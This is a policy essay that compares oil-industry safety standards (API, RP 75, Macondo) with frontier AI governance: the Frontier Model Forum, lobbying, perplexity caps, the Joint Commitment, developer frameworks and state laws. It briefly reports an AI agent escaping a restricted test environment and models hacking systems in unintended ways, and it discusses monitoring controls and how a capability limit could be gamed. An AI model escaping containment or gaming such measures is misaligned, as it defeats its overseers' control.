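The Commission's evidence was mostly what people in the industry had told it. It based the general finding on meetings and discussions with leading figures, and the claim about declining standards on statements by industry officials. The phrase "lowest common denominator" came from one representative. Insiders were well placed to know, and they probably found it uncomfortable to criticise their own association to a presidential inquiry. But after Macondo, a large operator with strict internal rules also had a motive to blame the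 weaker companies and the standards that suited them. Confirming the decline would require comparing successive editions of API's documents with the leading operators' own requirements at the time.

The claim also doesn't match API's voting rule. The model predicts a standard that almost all operators can meet if approval requires eight or nine of nine votes, but not if it requires six. Perhaps committees aim for near-unanimity in practice because they have to try to resolve every objection, and softening the text is often the easiest way to do that.

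The Commission also had indirect evidence. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. This is weak evidence about API specifically, since regulation and enforcement also differed, and most deaths at work are a matter of occupational safety. But it suggests that firms do not have the fixed safety levels that the model assumes. Many Gulf operators already ran safety management systems on their rigs in the North Sea and Canada, so they could have met a stricter American standard without inventing anything.

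API responded to the Commission's report on 11 January 2011, the day it was published. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes Erik Milito, API's director for exploration and production, who called the report "a great disservice" to the industry's workers and objected to the Commission "casting doubt on an entire industry" after reviewing a single incident. API pointed out that it had developed more than 235 exploration and production standards, 80 of which were cited in government regulations. It supported more money for the regulator and hoped for faster approval of new wells.

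The complaint about a single incident is partly fair, because one blowout cannot show that hundreds of standards are weak. But the reply did not address the charge that lobbying had affected the standards. Regulators evidently found API's work good enough to use. If the Commission was right about its quality, the 80 citations also show how widely its weaknesses could spread.

The better defence of API is its technical knowledge, which the Commission itself called "significant" and "longstanding". Companies around the world use API documents. In 2010 the federal regulator had no meaningful rules of its own on cementing, and it would have needed many more engineers to write a full set. The Commission therefore wanted to keep drawing on the industry's expertise, but it wanted any new safety body to be separate from API.

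### Who decides at the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published nothing comparable to API's ballot. According to its *Annual Report*, discussions with outside experts in the working group on biological risk informed three of its briefs. One of them, on how much to disclose about safety tests, reflects "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms". But the report does not describe a vote, a required majority or a way to appeal.

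Outsiders therefore have input into some of the work but no seat on the board that oversees it. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field. The later version's account of governance does not mention the advisory board.

If all six members must accept a document before FMF publishes it, FMF is close to the unanimity row of the table. The effect may be milder than at API, because FMF admits only companies with a record of safety work, so its weakest member should be stronger on safety than the weakest oil producer. FMF also avoids many difficult votes by describing what companies do. A firm that would oppose a requirement set at level 6 has no reason to object to a brief reporting that some firms are at level 6, but such a brief doesn't oblige the other firms to catch up.

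### Lobbying and election spending by AI developers

When FMF started, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". FMF says it does not lobby. Its 501(c)(6) tax status, the usual one for American trade associations, would allow lobbying, so not lobbying is a choice that the board could reverse. US disclosure law generally does not count FMF's comments to federal agencies or its testimony to Congress as lobbying.

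The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) differs from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both writes standards and campaigns on the regulations that might cite them. But FMF's members lobby separately, on a much larger scale than anything FMF does. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives figures for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic almost tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Together the four spent more than $17 million in six months, while FMF's revenue for its entire 2025 financial year was $3 million. However, much of Google's and Microsoft's lobbying presumably has nothing to do with AI safety.

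Lobbying spending grew again in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of the large technology companies (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount, for a combined total of almost $6 million (24 Orë, *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington*, 2026). The American watchdog group POGO notes in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that the rise came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

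Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that political committees backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily in the 2026 midterms to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who promoted them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been the biggest donor to one of these committees, Leading the Future, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, is one of the people behind it.

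Lobbying totals do not show what a company asked for. The Financial Times report says the companies were trying to limit regulation and to influence the rules on data centres and advanced models. But in the summer of 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a call for regulation of frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three calls came within five weeks, during which Washington twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models. The nine firms behave in roughly the same way when a regulator threatens to act, although the three men may simply have been worried about what their models could do.

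### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

In late 2026, AI developers argued over the content of a possible standard. By July, many people in the industry thought AI progress might soon have to slow down, but no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could restrain development. A shared limit would let the companies slow down together, if they could agree on what to limit.

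OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to set an industry-wide limit on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so the limit would forbid companies from training a model whose perplexity fell below an agreed number.

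Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and thought the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not propose a number for that limit, a penalty for crossing it, or anyone to check compliance.

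Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

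*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example that supports the first objection. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit on perplexity would have treated them the same. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then apply them all at once.

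Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have had commercial reasons to object, but independent critics had raised similar concerns two days earlier, including that a company could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Pachocki had acknowledged that the measure leaves out progress after pretraining.

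They still support the proposal, because an imperfect limit would gain some time and companies could improve it later. Anthropic's own suggestions for tracking progress are harder to reduce to one number. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

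So far neither company has behaved quite like the firms in the model, which vote only for standards that place no burden on them. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). According to Constantin, OpenAI also temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and says this came "at a real competitive cost". But publishing a curve of scores burdens a company much less than halting development at a point on that curve.

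A limit on capability also changes who objects. Suppose the nine levels now measure how capable each firm's models are, and each firm votes for any ceiling it has not yet exceeded. A ceiling at 6 passes with six votes, over the objections of firms 7, 8 and 9. Those are the firms that most need restraining, and they can leave a voluntary scheme. Keeping all nine requires a ceiling at 9, which restrains nobody until the most capable firm tries to advance further.

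Under API's rules, Kaplan's objections would have counted as a negative vote with reasons, and a committee would have had to answer Anthropic in writing. The AI companies have no committee or ballot for the proposal, so nobody has to answer his objections. Larsen and colleagues made their support conditional on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki did not name one. Three of the companies under the limit would be the founders of SAFA, which might otherwise seem the natural choice if it opens in 2027.

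## Optional wording in industry safety standards

A committee that cannot agree on a strict requirement can often agree on weaker wording. In the model with nine firms, a company at level 2 would vote against a standard under which operators "shall" reach level 6. It would have little reason to oppose a standard under which they "should" reach level 6, because it could stay at level 2 and still conform.

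### Shall, should, may and consider

The American Petroleum Institute (API) gives fixed meanings to some of the words in its standards. "Shall" marks "a minimum requirement", according to the definitions quoted in Inspectioneering's *Reynolds Wrap Up* (2023), so a company that ignores a "shall" cannot claim to follow the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, something "advised but not required". "May" gives permission, for example to choose between two methods. "Consider" means only thinking about something, which is compulsory if the standard says "shall consider" but not if it says "should consider".

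A document's title does not settle how binding it is, since API's recommended practices can contain "shall" as well as "should". The wording has to be read sentence by sentence. Take the negative-pressure test that the crew misread at Macondo. A standard could deal with it in any of these ways (the sentences are invented):

- The operator shall carry out a negative-pressure test before removing the drilling mud.
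- The operator should carry out a negative-pressure test before removing the drilling mud.
- The operator shall consider carrying out a negative-pressure test.
- Operators commonly carry out a negative-pressure test at this stage.

An operator that skips the test breaks only the first rule. It could probably satisfy the third by noting in its files that someone had considered the test. The fourth describes what other companies do, without requiring anything.

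Real documents sometimes combine two soft words, such as "should" and "consider". PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, summarises API guidance on protecting the environment during well construction and includes the line "Operators should consider available industry standards and guidance". An operator could conform to this wording without looking at any standards or guidance.

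But the word "shall" is not enough to restrain a company in practice. The Macondo crew did carry out the test, so the first sentence above would have changed nothing that night. It does not define a pass or require anyone else to check the result. A rule also has to specify who must act, by when and at what threshold, and who judges the outcome, and it restrains little if the company can rewrite it alone.

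### What RP 75 asked of operators

The 2004 third edition of API RP 75, the recommended practice on offshore safety management, had thirteen elements. One set out general principles for running the programme. An operator following the other twelve would collect safety information about each facility, analyse the hazards, and write operating procedures and safe work practices. It would train its workers, maintain critical equipment, control changes and review a facility before start-up. It would also plan for emergencies, investigate incidents, commission audits and keep records.

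This is a sensible list, and a company that did all of it well would be much safer than one that did none. But most of the elements are activities, and an operator can analyse a hazard, record it and train people to work near it without reducing it.

The federal regulator also found gaps in the list. In 2013, as Delimatsis and colleagues describe, it added four elements that RP 75 had not covered to SEMS, the compulsory programme. "Stop work authority" lets workers halt a job they think is dangerous, and "ultimate work authority" settles who is in charge on the rig. The other two require a plan for employee participation and a way to report unsafe conditions. The reporting requirement mattered because workers on the Deepwater Horizon had feared reprisals.

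### What the Chemical Safety Board found missing

Volume 4 of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Macondo study (2016) criticised both RP 75 and the federal rules built on it. One of its headings is "No Goal-Setting Risk-Reduction Standard". The board wanted operators to reduce the risk of a major accident to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In Britain, where the principle comes from, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An operator with a complete set of procedures can still fail that test if it lacks an affordable safeguard.

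The board's most damaging finding was that many of the risk policies BP and Transocean had before the blowout would have satisfied the new federal requirements, according to Plant Engineering's article on the draft report, *Offshore risk management still inadequate, group says*. SEMS could still be useful, since the companies might have failed an audit of how they applied those policies. But the finding shows that the rules required little on paper that the companies at Macondo did not already have.

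The board also wanted more attention to major hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* asks API for a separate standard on "safety critical elements", the equipment, tasks and organisational arrangements that prevent a major accident. Each element would have its own performance standard, which for a blowout preventer might set a maximum closing time and a schedule of tests. The board asked for "the minimum necessary 'shall' requirements", so it evidently thought advice was not enough for these elements.

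The board's other main complaint was about measurement and responsibility. It wanted RP 75 to include key performance indicators and explicit duties on contractor oversight, corporate governance, human factors and workforce involvement, according to The Chemical Engineer's *After the spill*. Responsibility would extend beyond the operator, which matters when contractors do most of the work. Companies would also apply the "hierarchy of controls" by removing a hazard if possible before relying on procedures or protective equipment.

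ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") covers dangers that no committee has foreseen, but a regulator needs skilled staff to challenge a company's judgement of what is reasonably practicable. The old regulator had few inspectors and would have struggled to do that. A "shall" requirement, such as a fixed closing time for a valve, takes much less expertise to enforce but covers only that valve. The board was probably right to ask for both.

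### What the fourth edition changed

API published a fourth edition of RP 75 in December 2019 and told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board about it two months later, according to the board's *Status Change Summary*. The new edition answers part of the criticism. It is written for contractors as well as operators, and it gives more space to human performance and to how different companies' safety systems fit together on one facility.

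The board classed API's response as acceptable but kept its recommendation open. RP 75 remained a recommended practice, and a new edition does not change the law by itself, so the regulation did not require companies to adopt the better text. In 2023, Delimatsis and colleagues still described the federal benchmark as the third edition, which was by then 19 years old.

### When a regulation cites a recommendation

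Suppose a regulation orders operators to comply with a document made up mostly of "should" statements. A company's lawyer could argue that the company complies even if it does nothing, since the document defines its recommendations as optional. An inspector would reply that the agency must have intended the citation to have some effect.

The Interior Department first tried to make optional wording binding through its interim drilling safety rule of October 2010, which defined "should" as "must" in any incorporated document. The industry objected that this turned thousands of recommendations into legal requirements at once, including advice that engineers had never intended as law. The department dropped the provision from the final rule in 2012.

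The objection had some merit. Engineers use "should" for advice that is right for most wells but wrong for a few, and converting every "should" into a requirement removes the exceptions. It also gives future committees a reason to leave out good advice, because ignoring anything they include could become an offence. But if no "should" is converted, an agency can cite a long technical document and gain few enforceable requirements.

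For SEMS, the department wrote the main duties itself. Operators must have a programme, it must address the listed elements, and it must meet or exceed RP 75. These rules make the programme as a whole mandatory but don't specify how good a hazard analysis has to be, so the weakness the board identified remained after the advice became law.

### When flexible wording is justified

API opposed compulsory SEMS in the years before the blowout and argued for flexibility. According to Delimatsis and colleagues, API claimed that the offshore industry had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes could suit each company's culture, and that a detailed plan on paper would not guarantee better performance.

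The blowout weakened the argument from the safety record, since it happened while the rule was still pending. The argument about paper plans has better support. The regulator later found that some companies put more effort into documenting compliance than into managing risk, as Plant Engineering reported. In a draft quoted in ISHN's *CSB* (2016), the Chemical Safety Board complained of "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" in the Gulf. API could fairly say that it had predicted this. But the same evidence undermines its preference for voluntary programmes, because a company that does the minimum under a compulsory rule is unlikely to do more under an optional one.

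A shallow-water platform with a few ageing wells does not need the same procedures as a rig drilling in deep water. Fixed rules also become outdated, as the old federal ones had, and a detailed "shall" can stop a company from using a safer method that did not exist when the committee voted.

These are good reasons to leave the method open, but weaker reasons to leave the goal open or to let a company judge for itself whether it has met the goal. Flexible wording works best when a company that departs from the usual method has to justify its choice to a knowledgeable reviewer who can reject it. Before 2010, offshore operators in US waters rarely faced such a reviewer.

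### A Frontier Model Forum report

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains how developers find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It covers three methods:

1. A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, for instance, it probably adds no biological risk.
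2. A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm. For biological weapons, this might be practical laboratory work.
3. A *threat simulation* runs through much of an attack from start to finish. Novices might attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model, so that researchers can measure how much it helps.

The report has useful technical content and recommends some separation between the people who build a model and those who assess it. But it contains few requirements that a company could violate. It states that developers "may adapt these approaches to their unique situations" and that any method that rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety "may be equally valid".

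The report discusses when the tests are most useful but sets no deadline for any of them. The danger threshold comes from each developer's own framework, and developers also "select the most appropriate method for each in-scope model". The first method relies on the developer's earlier judgement, so a company that wrongly cleared its last model can clear the next one by showing that the new model is no more capable.

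The case for flexible methods is still stronger in AI than it was offshore. In April 2025 the Forum listed LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research tasks, among the common benchmarks, and warned that developers replace such tests once models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. A standard that set a pass mark on one of these tests could be out of date before a five-year review like API's.

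A rule could still be firm about everything except the method. Another invented example is "A developer shall complete a threat simulation before releasing any model that passes its bottleneck tests, and shall give the results to an outside evaluator 30 days before release." This wording specifies the actor, the trigger and the deadline, while allowing scientists to keep improving the simulation. A fuller rule would also specify what the evaluator may do with a bad result.

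### The Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment, which six companies signed in September 2026, is firmer than the Forum's report because the companies promised to act. It is harder to tell how firm it is, because journalists describe it with different verbs. According to Mascellino, companies "should" establish the four layers of control. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses "must" and "mandates", but these words are apparently the reporter's, since the clauses it quotes begin with plain verbs such as "implement" and "empower".

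In an API standard, that difference in verbs would decide whether a company conformed. It matters less here because the signatories declared near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise regardless of the earlier verb.

In the first clause, companies agree to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" means these areas are only examples, so a company could add other dangers or argue that one it has neglected was never included. The controls must be "robust", but the clause includes no measure of robustness. It also covers models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious response to the break-ins companies had disclosed before the signing. Anthropic alone had reported four, and Meta had also disclosed an incident during testing, as Mascellino notes.

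The second and third clauses depend on the phrase "operating as intended". An internal team and then an outside auditor check whether the controls work as the company meant them to. A weak control can pass this test. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all dangerous requests and it catches half, it passes. The Chemical Safety Board similarly complained that under SEMS an operator could complete every activity without reducing risk to any particular level.

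The clauses require problems to be "remediated", but they set no deadline for repairs and do not require a company to withhold a model until it has made them. The deadlines agreed in December do not cover repairs either. The fourth clause gives oversight to an independent committee of the company's board, so the final judgement is also made within the company.

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) called the terms "voluntary safety standards". The terms are closer to a list of activities, as RP 75 was. The companies could turn them into standards by agreeing on levels of performance at their regular meetings. The minimum internal standards due in January 2027 will be an early sign of whether the companies intend to do this.

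The Joint Commitment improves in one respect on the voluntary commitments that several of the same companies made to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where the 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. They soon covered almost every leading model if "current" meant July 2023, but they exempted a company that merely matched its best rival if the frontier moved with each release. The Joint Commitment has no such exemption and applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, although the reported clauses do not define "frontier".

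The table compares some of the oil and AI wording. The Chemical Safety Board's phrases are what it asked API to write, so they are at the firmer end of the range.

| Type of clause | Oil | AI | What the AI wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | "Operators should consider available industry standards and guidance" (PetroWiki) | "Developers may adapt these approaches to their unique situations" (Frontier Model Forum) | How far a developer can depart from the method |
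| Goal | Major accident risk "as low as reasonably practical" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board) | Controls "operating as intended" (Free Press Journal) | How much risk may remain |
| Minimum duty | "the minimum necessary 'shall' requirements" (U.S. Chemical Safety Board) | "Commit to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" (White House) | How much testing is enough, and what result stops a release |

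(Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.)

### The companies' own frameworks

The most specific AI commitments are in the frontier safety frameworks that each developer writes for itself. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training create a known threat. OpenAI must then put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development.

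This specifies who acts, at what threshold and when, which is more than RP 75 did for most hazards. But OpenAI also makes the judgment itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels. The February 2025 edition recommended, but did not require, security levels for them. Google added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which makes the commitment weaker than an unconditional "shall".

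Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the firmest wording of the three. From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and several of the stricter measures are now among the recommendations. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models.

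Anthropic's reason was competition. Kaplan argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if rivals carried on, and the company thought a pause by careful developers could leave the least careful ones in front. The National Commission had seen much the same problem among oil companies. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it promised to pause, and such a promise matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing.

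OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every developer adopted such a clause, a single careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

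The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

An oil company can ignore advice in RP 75 that it finds inconvenient, but to change the wording it would have to persuade an API committee, win a ballot and answer the objections. The AI developers changed their frameworks by internal decision. California now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes, but nobody outside the company votes on them.

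## How governments give private standards legal force

A private standard is not legally binding until a government attaches some legal consequence to it. Regulators, courts and legislatures can each do this, and a government can also approve a private organisation to do work that officials would otherwise do. These forms of regulatory recognition differ in how much pressure they put on companies to follow a standard, who can change the standard afterwards, and how much control the regulator keeps.

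In a hypothetical example, an API standard forbids operators from pumping cement into a well until a laboratory has tested the mixture and found it stable. The consequences for an operator that pumps early depend on how the government has recognized the standard.

### From advice to delegation

In the weakest form, the regulator cites a standard in non-binding guidance as a good way to meet its rules. An operator that departs from the standard has not broken the law by doing so, though an inspector may ask why. The American Petroleum Institute (API) can revise the standard whenever its committee agrees, and the regulator can drop the citation without a formal rule-making. The regulator keeps nearly all its control, but busy inspectors may come to treat the cited method as the only acceptable one. In Norway, offshore regulations mostly state a required result, and separate guidelines name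 suitable standards. A company that follows a named standard can normally assume it has met the regulation, but a company that prefers another method has to document that it works.

A standard can also serve as evidence of reasonable care in court. If the cement fails and injured workers sue, their lawyers can use the standard to show what a careful operator would have done, and an operator that followed it can cite it in defence. US courts treat such evidence as relevant but not decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. API controls the text, and the regulator gives up nothing because it takes no part, but a court can act only after the harm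 has happened.

European Union law often uses a stronger device, the presumption of conformity. A law on machinery, for example, states general safety requirements and leaves the detail to European standards bodies. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to their standard, authorities, including the Commission, must presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Under this system, an operator that used a different cement test would have to prove that its test was good enough. If the standards body revises the standard, the new edition carries the presumption only after the Commission publishes a new reference, which it can refuse to do.

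Incorporation by reference makes a private standard compulsory, so an operator that violates it breaks the law. A US agency can incorporate only a specific edition. If the American Petroleum Institute (API) revises the standard, the old edition remains the law until the agency completes another rule-making, so API cannot change the law by itself. The agency can also leave out parts of the text or add its own requirements, as regulators did with the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule, but it leaves most of the drafting to API.

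Governments go furthest when they approve a private body to do part of a regulator's job, as BSEE did when it let COS accredit audit firms. In the cement example, a private body would decide whether each operator's testing was adequate. Such a body can usually change its own methods, unless the government has kept the right to approve changes. The regulator no longer judges individual cases. It can withdraw its approval, but that threat is credible only if its own staff or another organisation could take over the work.

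### How much oil regulators rely on API

IOGP's report 426, from 2010, counted 225 references to API standards in the documents of 14 regulators, an average of 16 each. Delimatsis and colleagues describe API's standards as the ones national regulators use most. In the United States, BSEE's offshore rules incorporate more than 125 standards from API and other bodies, according to the National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023). The two counts are not directly comparable, because IOGP presumably counted a standard once for each regulator that cited it.

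Many of the incorporated documents cover a single component or task, such as platform and piping design, inspection, or testing. The National Academies call such rules "micro-means" regulations because they prescribe a method for one small part of a system. A "micro-ends" regulation prescribes a result, such as the ability of a blowout preventer's shear rams to seal the well. SEMS is a "macro-means" regulation because it prescribes a management process for the whole operation.

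Micro-means rules suit a regulator with few specialists. An inspector can quickly compare a valve with its specification, and the requirement will stand up in court. But a hundred component standards do not cover how the components work together, or the kind of management failure that led to Macondo. The National Academies also warn that companies and regulators can start to equate compliance with safety.

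The US rules also impose a broader duty on operators to use "recognized engineering practices" that reduce risks to the lowest practicable level. This sounds close to the ALARP principle the Chemical Safety Board wanted. It also gives some legal weight to standards that BSEE has never incorporated, since an inspector can cite one as evidence of recognized practice. Enforcing the duty requires someone who can judge what is practicable on a particular well.

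### The costs of borrowing a standard

The most obvious drawback is that the cited edition can become outdated, as happened with RP 75. BSEE's rules reduce this problem by letting an operator use a later edition if the operator shows that it is at least as protective and gets written approval first. This helps companies that want to do better but doesn't require the others to adopt the later edition.

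Citing "the latest edition" of a standard would keep an agency's rules current, but it would also let an API ballot change federal law without public comment or an official decision. If a committee weakened its standard, the law would become weaker too. Citing a fixed edition prevents this but keeps old text in force.

Public access is another difficulty, because standards bodies hold copyright in their documents and many charge for them. A person may therefore have to pay to read part of the law. US rules require incorporated material to be "reasonably available" to those it affects. API offers free read-only copies of many of the documents that regulations cite, which are adequate for checking one clause but awkward for comparing editions. Courts have moved towards openness. In 2023 a US federal appeals court ruled that a non-profit could post incorporated standards online for free, and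 in 2024 the EU's highest court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing certain harmonised standards.

The loss of expertise is harder to measure. An agency that borrows its technical rules needs fewer people who can write them, and after some years it may lack people who can tell whether a new edition is weaker than the last. In 2006 the old regulator, MMS, asked who should check operators' safety plans. Delimatsis and colleagues report that most respondents preferred an outside party, partly because MMS might lack the resources and expertise to approve even one plan per operator. Industry had an obvious interest in that answer, but it was plausible given how few inspectors MMS had. Reliance on API probably resulted from the agency's weakness and helped prolong it.

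The National Academies list a "least common denominator" problem among the drawbacks of consensus standards. The industry's representative had used nearly the same phrase to the National Commission more than a decade earlier.

### Why regulators borrow anyway

An offshore agency would find it hard to write and maintain 125 technical documents on subjects from welding to floating platforms. Engineers who build the equipment know where it fails, and API can bring them together at the industry's expense. Since 1996, the law has required federal agencies to use private consensus standards unless doing so would be impractical or illegal.

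Shared standards also make it easier to work across borders. A manufacturer can sell one valve design in several countries, and an owner can move a rig between them without replacing sound equipment to meet a slightly different rule. This benefit may be larger in AI, where a developer can release a model in dozens of countries on the same day.

Speed is another reason for governments to adopt private standards. The National Academies found that deepwater technology had advanced much faster than either standards or regulations could follow. Standards committees are slow, but writing a federal rule from scratch usually takes longer.

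### What California and New York ask about industry standards

No American law yet incorporates a Frontier Model Forum document the way BSEE's rules incorporate API documents. State laws recognise industry practice more loosely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

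The law only requires a developer to describe its use of outside standards, so a company could lawfully say that it uses very few. But once a developer writes a practice into its framework, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation for not following it. A voluntary FMF recommendation can therefore become enforceable against a company that adopts it while remaining optional for a competitor that does not.

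Under SB 53, the developer chooses which standards to adopt and can change its choice later if it publishes its reasons. California gives up control over the content, and no official has to decide whether an FMF brief represents an industry consensus. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the basic design. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. This process also produces information lawmakers can use to write firmer rules. The design works less well if companies disclose little that outsiders can verify.

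New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's approach closely, requires developers to answer the same question about standards and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws together for their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

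### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale accidents and loss of control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including the developers.

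Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can cite its adherence as evidence that it meets the Act's obligations, though only a harmonised European standard can provide a full presumption of conformity. A company that does not sign has the same obligations but must show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

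Signatories cannot rewrite the code as they can their own frameworks. The Commission and the member states had to find it adequate before companies could rely on it. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued its own common rules. As in the model of nine firms, such a threat can push the industry to accept a stricter standard.

Under the code, developers that sign still set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and judge their models against them. The Commission can challenge those judgements, but it needs staff who understand the evidence.

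### NIST and CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that writes voluntary documents, whereas in oil, private committees write documents and the government makes them compulsory. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sets out how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. In February 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, launched an initiative to encourage industry-led standards for AI agents.

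Other governments can still attach legal consequences to NIST's work. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to some companies that find and deal with their own violations while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI. The law refers to the most recent version of that guidance, so NIST can change the standard for the defence without action by Texas lawmakers. The law also accepts other recognised risk frameworks, which could include a private one.

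A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have expanded CAISI's role. Shapero (2026) reported that CAISI would oversee voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security and license private organisations to check whether laboratories complied. The guidelines would have come from the government, but the licensed organisations would have made the day-to-day judgements about compliance.

### Private verifiers and the liability shield

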